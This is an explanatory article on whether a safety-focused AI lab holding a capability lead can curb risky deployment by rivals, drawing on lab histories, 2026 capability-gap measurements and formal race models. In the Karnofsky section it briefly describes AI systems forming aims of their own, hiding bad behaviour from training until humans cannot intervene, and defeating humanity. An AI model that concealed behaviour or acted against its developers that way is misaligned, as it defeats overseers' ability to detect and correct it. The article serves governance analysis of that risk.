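# Replacing the leading AI lab with a safer organisation: can a capability lead prevent risky deployment by others?

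## What is the argument for putting a safer organisation in the lead?

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most kinds of work. Several of their founders have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses them as weapons or because the systems act against their makers' wishes. Some people who share that fear are campaigning for a halt or strict regulation. Others have founded, joined or funded AI companies because they think somebody will build the technology anyway, and that the world is safer if a careful organisation gets there first. Whether they are right depends largely on what the leading organisation can do about the companies behind it.

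A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab's *capability lead* over a rival is the time the rival would need to reach the lab's present level, usually given in months. A *safer organisation* is a lab more willing than its rivals to give up speed or profit to lower the risk of catastrophe. This depends on how the lab acts, so its mission statement is not enough to show whether it qualifies.

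*Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether inside or outside the company that built it. A lab can use a new model for its own software and research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and outsiders may not know. The model may have access to the company's servers and may help train its successor. *Risky deployment* means deploying a model that could cause catastrophe through misuse or by acting against its developers' intentions.

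### The idea in the labs' founding documents

The hope that careful people would build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first predates today's chatbots. In a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced it to DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. Alexander guessed that DeepMind's founders wanted to gather the best researchers in one place under safety-conscious leaders, so that they could take their time checking their work without competitors to race against.

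After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, OpenAI's founders saw Google as their main rival. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that draws on the later lawsuit between the two men. Within a month Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that safety be a basic requirement. A November 2015 email, which OpenAI has also published, describes planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the organisation released any technology that might endanger humanity.

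In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. OpenAI hoped to become that institution. Fortune (2015) contrasted it with Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, where commercial interests ultimately guided research. Musk was blunter in private, telling his colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

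Musk's complaint is about who would hold the power, not whether the AI would be safe. OpenAI's founders had both concerns, which support different conclusions about whether one group should lead. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker in which many AI agents of about equal ability would keep any single bad actor in check, which is a reason for nobody to have a large lead. Two months earlier, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, had made an argument that favoured keeping the careful group ahead. He considered the case where progress is sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Publishing everything would then help any unscrupulous group with enough hardware, so he thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal.

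The case for leading became formal policy in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capability because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also makes an unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. At least on paper, then, OpenAI wanted a careful project to lead even if that project was not its own.

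OpenAI (2025) still quoted the line about the cutting edge in a letter to California's attorney general defending a change in its corporate structure. The promise to stand aside does not appear in *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published in April. Altman did foresee periods of working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, and wrote that no lab can secure a good future alone.

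Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI researchers left to set up what Alexander described as an "even-more-safety-conscious alternative". By the time of Alexander's post it had raised $580 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is obviously not a neutral source, but his account is the most detailed available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the founding idea was to build AI carefully, publish safety methods that others could adopt, and draw competitors towards better practice by competing for staff and customers. His test is whether total risk from AI is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He describes the strategy as influence by example, for which he thinks being the leader is useful but not strictly necessary, and he rejects many outsiders' view that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

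Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The company's manifesto, *Superintelligence is within reach*, describes a lab with one goal and one product. It would raise capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and its business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Over the next two years, the company published no research and sold nothing, but it had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A lab this quiet can do little to set an example for others, and the manifesto contains no account of what would happen to other labs' projects once its own succeeded.

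In these stories, OpenAI is first the careful newcomer and, six years later, the incumbent that a more careful newcomer has to improve on. One explanation is that labs become less cautious as they grow. Another is that each attempt to found a safer lab adds a competitor. Alexander thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. Later evidence is needed to judge how the labs behaved after their founding, but the pattern alone is a reason to state what must be true for the argument to hold.

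### Karnofsky's minefield

The founders' emails largely assume the central dilemma, which *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) explains. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, so he is not a neutral judge of whether careful people should build AI.

He compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield. Everyone wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine, and each mine is big enough to endanger all the racers, including the careful ones.

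Karnofsky's argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that AI that can automate the work of advancing science and technology may arrive soon. The second is that there is a serious risk that such systems will form aims of their own and defeat humanity. The third is that developers will find it hard to tell whether a system is dangerous, because training that penalises bad behaviour may only teach the system to hide it until humans can no longer intervene. A reader who rejects the third assumption will find the race much less frightening, since developers who could identify dangerous systems would have every selfish reason to avoid them.

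He calls the two sides of the dilemma *action risk* and *inaction risk*. Action risk is the danger that a lab trains a powerful system, misjudges it and causes the disaster itself. Inaction risk is the danger from what others deploy if the lab holds back. A lab that stops work brings its action risk close to zero, but the remaining inaction risk depends on who else is building, how far along they are and how careful they are.

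Alexander used the same reasoning to explain why people worried about AI did not simply campaign against AI companies. Shaming would work best on the companies most capable of shame, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less. He asked whether one would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He admitted that the dates were made up, and that if the gap were thirty years instead of four, the extra time for safety research might be worth more than having the better company in the lead.

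Karnofsky hopes that cautious actors will together have the power to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping deployed systems from causing a catastrophe. His cautious actors include governments as well as companies, so this hope depends on their combined strength and doesn't require a single careful company to be in the lead.

His proposals for using that strength fall roughly under three heads:

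- **Delaying others.** Careful labs keep some research secret and guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who steals them to run a copy cheaply. Governments watch for dangerous projects and, in an emergency, shut them down.
- **Influencing others.** Careful labs measure and demonstrate the danger, strike deals with rivals who would also prefer to go slowly, and adopt voluntary standards that may later harden into regulation and treaties.
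- **Protecting the world.** Once a lab has powerful systems it can trust, it puts them to work finding and patching security holes, spotting misbehaving AI and improving safety methods for everyone.

Karnofsky stresses that a company would do few of these things for profit. He would be nervous even if making a safe system took only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

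To work through the details, he imagined a company that could build transformative AI within a year and had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy anything similar. He assumed both the lead and the company's good intentions.

### Four premises

The case for putting a safer organisation in front needs more than the dilemma. It rests on four claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others:

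1. A careful lab can take the lead and hold it.
2. The lab will stay careful.
3. The lead lets the lab lower the danger from others by delaying them, influencing them or protecting the world against what they build.
4. The gain exceeds the harm that the lab does by speeding up the race.

All four assume that care makes a real difference to the outcome. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and safeguard their models, and on whether they will hold a model back. He is responding to people he recalls describing AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he were wrong and the risk were fixed, swapping one lab for another would change nothing of importance.

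Taking the lead is expensive. When Altman and Brockman started OpenAI, they planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. According to the account OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 its leaders estimated how much computing power AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Hardly any donor gives that much, so a careful lab that wants to lead must find investors or customers, and keep finding them because rivals are spending too. It will keep its lead only if rivals cannot quickly copy or steal its work.

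That need for money is the main reason to doubt that the lab will stay careful. The founders saw the problem and tried to guard against it. OpenAI adopted non-profit status, a board veto over dangerous releases and a Charter stating that its primary duty is to humanity, while Safe Superintelligence promised to ignore product cycles. Karnofsky points out that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for withholding a profitable but dangerous system, and he wants boards to be able to withhold one anyway. He also describes a problem that no legal structure removes. A lab deciding whether to deploy must compare its own systems with those of others, on poor evidence, and will find it easy to conclude that its own are safer. Commercial success doesn't test that conclusion, since making a model safe enough to sell may take much less work, and different work, than making sure it never acts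 against its owners.

Only the claim about lowering the danger from others connects a lead to anyone else's conduct. It requires *leverage*, the power to change what other developers do, which is different from being careful oneself. A lab could satisfy the first two premises, lead for years and behave impeccably, yet have no leverage. The company in second place would then reach the same level of ability some months later and deploy whatever it liked.

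The disagreement about speeding up the race is mostly over how much harm it does. Amodei acknowledges a tension, because a leading company can push others harder to raise their standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He believes that Anthropic's record, mistakes included, vindicates the strategy. A sceptic can answer that the lab adds to the pressure on its rivals throughout its climb to first place, while the benefit comes only if it gets there, remains careful and then finds a use for its position.

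### Replacing a careless lab and adding a careful one

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on leverage. Suppose that each lab that deploys very powerful AI has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, 20% for a careless lab and 5% for a careful one. Suppose also that these risks are independent, so one lab's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. The chance that no lab causes a catastrophe is then the product of each lab's chance of avoiding one.

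| Labs that deploy | Chance that none causes a catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two careless labs | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 36% |
| One careless lab and one careful lab | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 24% |
| Two careless labs and one careful lab | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.608 | 39.2% |

Replacing a careless lab with a careful one cuts the total risk by a third, to 24%. Adding the careful lab to the two that already exist raises the total to 39.2%, because the new lab brings its own 5% risk and the other two are still there. People who argue for putting a safer organisation in the lead often have replacement in mind, but when they found a company, they are, at least at first, doing something closer to adding a lab. The newcomer becomes a replacement only if it takes so many researchers, investors or customers from a careless rival that the rival drops out or becomes more careful. OpenAI's promise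 to stop competing was an attempt to get the same result by taking its own lab out of the race.

Even a true replacement leaves most of the risk in place. If the new lab were perfectly safe, the total risk would still be 20%, all of it from the careless lab now in second place, which would still deploy as before.

The totals in the table are the same whether the careful lab deploys first or last, so in this model a lead alone does not reduce the risk. It helps only if it gives the careful lab leverage over the others. Suppose that the careful lab joins the two careless ones, deploys first and, if it doesn't cause a catastrophe, has some chance of preventing both of the others from deploying. If it is certain to stop them, the total risk falls to 5%. If it has a one in ten chance, the total is 35.8%, just below the 36% that the world faced before the careful lab existed. A modest amount of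 leverage would therefore offset the risk that the careful lab adds.

But a little extra haste is enough to cancel that benefit. If the newcomer's arrival makes the other two labs hurry, raising each one's risk from 20% to 22%, the same one-in-ten chance of stopping them leaves the total risk at 38.5%. The careful lab would then need about a one-in-six chance of stopping them to break even. Nobody can measure such quantities to within a few percentage points, which is one reason informed people who agree about the danger still disagree about whether to build.

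The assumption of independence is almost certainly too strong. Frontier labs train similar systems by similar methods, and a hidden flaw in those methods could cause all of them to fail. In the extreme case, where the careless labs all fail together and anything that makes the careful lab fail makes them fail too, the total risk is 20% in every row of the table. The more the labs' failures are correlated, the less replacing a lab reduces the risk and the less adding one increases it.

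Another objection is that powerful AI may be a prize only one lab can win. Altman, in his email about who should "do it first", and Musk, in his alarm that DeepMind might win, both seem to see it that way. If the first success ends the contest, the total risk is just the winner's own, 20% for a careless lab and 5% for a careful one. Adding a careful lab with a one-in-three chance of winning then lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. The argument is strongest in this setting, but only because the setting assumes the third premise. The contest ends only if the winner is able and willing to end it, or if the winner's systems make the losers' harmless. In Alexander's example, OpenAI reaches superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook in 2044, so Facebook's system still adds risk unless something happens in those four years to stop it or make it harmless.

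## How large are the leads that AI companies hold?

Alexander invented the four-year gap between OpenAI and Facebook in his example, and the real gaps are much shorter. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These short leads help explain why Amodei thinks a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is substantial. He has an interest in making the delay look significant, but independent measurements are fairly close to his estimates.

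### How to measure a lead

The simplest estimate uses one *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. The gap is the time between the leader reaching a given score and a rival matching it. This estimate covers only the skill that the benchmark tests, and it stops working once several models score close to full marks. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now become too easy within months.

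The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. The choice of tests and weights affects which company appears to be ahead, and the firm revises it often. Analysts were using version 4.1 of the index earlier in 2026, while Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1.

The research group Epoch AI relies less on hand-picked weights in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that each model has a single level of capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is then:

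expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the available scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

New data can change the estimates for old models. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.03 using data up to December 2025. In its May 2026 figures, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.72 to 153.45.

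Most comparisons also cover only released models, and developers choose which results to publish. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it reported scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) points out that the list had no serious mathematics benchmarks and none on long documents, cybersecurity or biology.

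The same analysis distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is strictly the forward-looking gap, but measuring that requires a forecast, so most published figures give the backward-looking gap. The two differ when companies improve at different rates. If the leader gains two points a month and the follower gains one, a ten-point gap is five months looking backward and ten months looking forward.

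Kimi K3 shows how much the answer depends on the method:

| Measure | Chinese lag behind the US |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, looking backward | about 1.5 months |
| ECI, looking backward | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, looking backward | more than 7 months |
| ECI, forecast time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | about 9 to 11 months |

Anyone who wanted to call China close behind, or far behind, could find a respectable figure for it.

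### The gaps in 2026

The gap between the top American companies is about as large as the measurement error. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI took the highest score among public models from Google in December 2025, Google regained it on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI took it back on 5 March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, scored 156.2, which Google had passed eight weeks earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 a week after Opus 4.7, but the uncertainty ranges of these two models mostly overlap.

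Other measures show similar gaps between the companies but rank them in a different order. At the end of April, GPT-5.5 had 60 points on the Intelligence Index and the best models from Google and Anthropic had 57 each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stanford HAI put Anthropic's rating at 1,503 and OpenAI's at 1,481, with xAI and Google in between. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, a lead small enough that it can disappear with the next release.

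American companies have a longer and steadier lead over Chinese ones. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, and up to December 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. K3's lag of about five months in July was shorter than this average. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a similar estimate from Mozilla. By late November, forecasts were moving towards a wider gap, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible gap of up to nine months.

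Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which can make a long lead sound small. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. This is a difference in scores, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the leader's score rises by 3% a year, a 3% gap is a lead of about a year.

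The third gap is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, and *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and puts GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, 3.4 months behind. The gap on that measure has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

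The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the open-weight lag partly overlaps with the Chinese lag. The open-weight lag is especially relevant to risk because developers can't take back published weights, and people who download them can remove the safeguards. A new ability stays for roughly four months with companies that can restrict it, as long as somebody keeps publishing models of that quality.

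### Unreleased models

None of these figures include models that companies have built but not released. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. She also reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

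Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long the hidden part of a lead can be. Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it launched on 7 April through a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, came out on 9 June. Dating Anthropic's progress by the release of Fable 5 would put it 15 weeks late, which is longer than most of the measured gaps between American companies.

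Some models are never released. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it described as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks and as one of many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

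A public gap can be corrected for this if both companies' delays are known:

real lead = public gap + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

Suppose the gap between public releases is five months, the leader waits three and a half months before releasing a model, and the rival waits half a month. The leader's real lead is then eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing may hide about a month of their lead over China. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models back, so the delays may cancel out between those two. Outsiders can't check this, and neither company can be sure where it stands against the other.

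### How rivals catch up

Much of what a leader learns eventually reaches its rivals. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a model design built around attention, which relates each piece of text to all the others. Other companies' large language models now build on the same design. According to an analyst interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Chinese labs have since found ways to do the attention calculation with much less computing power. Even when the leader publishes nothing, rivals can see from a successful product which direction is worth pursuing.

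Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both began with people who had left OpenAI. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists returning staff and espionage among the American sources of Chinese capability. It is hard to estimate how many months any one departure takes off a lead.

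The most disputed route is *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on the outputs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

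The documents show that distillation happens, but not how much time it saves. The effects of American companies' efforts to make it harder are better evidence, though the report of them here relies on one anonymous source. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship model, partly because of more effective safeguards against distillation. Chinese labs' rapid progress also has other possible explanations, including more efficient methods and the fact that following is easier than leading.

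How much a lead matters depends partly on how much rivals rely on distillation, which is training on the outputs of the leader's models. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A rival that depends on those companies' outputs would presumably slow down too, while one that relies on its own data, chips and researchers would keep advancing.

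Stealing the leader's model weights is the fastest way for a rival to catch up. The rival would immediately have the leader's model, however large the gap had been. It would still need chips to run the model, and might not know how to train the next one. Anthropic said that improving the security of its weights was one of the two main purposes of its six-week delay.

A rival's computing power limits how fast it can act on what it has learned. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures quoted in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in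 overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times.

The chip shortage has also pushed Chinese labs to make their models more efficient. Z.AI says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Even if the restrictions lengthen the American lead over China, they do little to lengthen one American company's lead over another, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all buy advanced chips. These companies also recruit from the same pool of researchers.

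### Would automated research widen a lead?

If AI models do more of the work of improving AI, the company with the best models might widen its lead. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

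METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the former pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. The 1.4 figure may mean that other labs have sped up less, or that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks some of its speed-up could spread to other developers.

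If automation makes a lab's progress five times faster, a three-month lead over its nearest rival may mean as large a difference in capability as a fifteen-month lead did before. But people at the leading lab still have only three months to read test results, investigate strange behaviour and decide whether to deploy, and they have five times as much new capability to examine. AI can do part of that checking if the staff have good reason to trust it.

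Whether the lead grows in calendar time depends on when the rival gets the same speed-up. Six months after the leader speeds up, the position would be as follows:

| When the rival speeds up | Gap in months of former progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 27 | 27 months |
| Three months after the leader, when its models become as good as the leader's were | 15 | 3 months |
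| At the same time as the leader | 3 | about 18 days |

A three-month lead lengthens only if the rival speeds up more than three months after the leader does. If both companies become five times as fast at the same time, the lead shrinks to less than three weeks, because the rival needs only a fifth of the time to catch up to where the leader was.

Rivals will probably get the speed-up soon. The top American companies' public models are weeks or a few months apart, so each company should soon have AI researchers of similar quality. A company that is behind can also pay to use the leader's public models for coding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's finding consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying.

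But a leader can keep its best research model to itself, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. Experiments also need chips, so a company with more computing power may get more out of the same AI researchers. The speed-up may also compound, as each better model accelerates work on the next. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If she is right about compounding, a constant three-month lead would mean a growing gap in ability.

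Chinese companies may get the speed-up late because they have less computing power and are losing access to American models. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggests that this prospect has made American labs less worried about China catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too close together for any of them to count on the others getting the speed-up late.

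## Does a larger lead make for a more careful race?

A lead of a few months helps safety only if the leader can use some of that time for precautions. Precautions take time, and a lab that takes too many may fall behind a rival that takes fewer. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off. The models are too simple to forecast what OpenAI or Anthropic will do, but they help identify when a leader could be careful and when it would be pushed to hurry.

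### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

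A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to companies. A company might prefer a rival's win to a disaster because coming first is not worth much more than coming second, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

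Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap, Δ, and has chosen a safety level s. The follower can do one of two things:

- **Let the leader win.** The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower. The follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** To get the higher score, the follower must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ.

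The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ / e

The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore the gap divided by the follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the paper's formula. If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.3 from letting the leader win and slightly less from overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would expect 0.36 from letting the leader win and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

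The gap is measured in the same units as safety, so applying the formula to a real lead requires an estimate of the *alignment tax*, the extra time, money or lost performance needed to make a model safe. If complete safety takes six months and the lead is three months, the gap is 0.5. The leader can then take half of the precautions when racing a rival with an enmity of 1, and all of them when the rival's enmity is 0.5 or less. Halving the time needed for complete safety would widen the gap as much as doubling the lead.

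Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the calculation uses only the follower's. A leader that doesn't mind losing faces the same limit as one that is desperate to win, because the limit depends on what the follower would do. In this model, replacing a careless leader with a well-meaning one of equal capability leaves the winner's safety unchanged. The replacement could make the race more dangerous if the follower minds losing to the new leader more than to the old one.

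A well-meaning leader has another option if it can commit in advance to complete safety, whatever happens. Suppose again that the gap is 0.2 and the follower's enmity is 1. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%. This commitment is hard to keep because, once the follower has settled just under 0.8, the leader could retake first place by lowering its safety very slightly, and the two teams would start undercutting each other again.

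### More teams and better information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the winner has a smaller lead to give up for safety. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is then μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five.

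The paper's more surprising result is that information can be harmful. When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, its formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows its rival is just behind can see exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether a small cut would change the result. But when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against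 many competitors.

These results depend heavily on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) calls this a cliff. A tiny cut in safety adds only a tiny risk but can win the whole prize, so teams keep cutting.

The post replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that rises smoothly as a team puts more resources into speed. A team should then move resources from safety to speed only if:

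(relative fall in its chance of safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

Suppose a team can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative rise of 10%, by cutting its chance of building safe AI from 80% to 76%, a relative fall of 5%. The ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.5, and the trade is worthwhile only if this is less than the share of expected value the team would lose if its rival won instead. If the rival is equally safe and its success would be worth 60% as much to the team as its own, that share is 0.4 and the team should keep its precautions. If the team thinks the rival is only half as safe, the share rises to 0.7 and the team should cut corners. A team therefore has more reason to reduce its own precautions when it thinks its rival is less safe.

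A lead still encourages caution in the smoother model, but the effect is gradual. A team that already has a 90% chance of winning can gain at most ten percentage points, an increase of one ninth, so it has little to gain from taking risks. The same ten points would double the chance of a follower starting at 10%.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a race between two competitors and varies how decisive it is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of victory. The 2013 model is the extreme case, in which any advantage guarantees victory. Under most of the assumptions tested, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private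 knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is often safer, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when they learn that they are close.

Publishing exact capabilities would probably show the top American companies that they are close to each other. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether they think such a small lead will decide the race.

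### Followers who gamble

The 2013 model also leaves out harm from the losers' systems. Emery and colleagues added it by making the overall risk depend on a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. For plausible weights, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases, because losers tend to be less capable competitors who take fewer precautions, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. A more careful leader would therefore reduce only part of the overall risk, and its caution might lead the follower to take fewer precautions.

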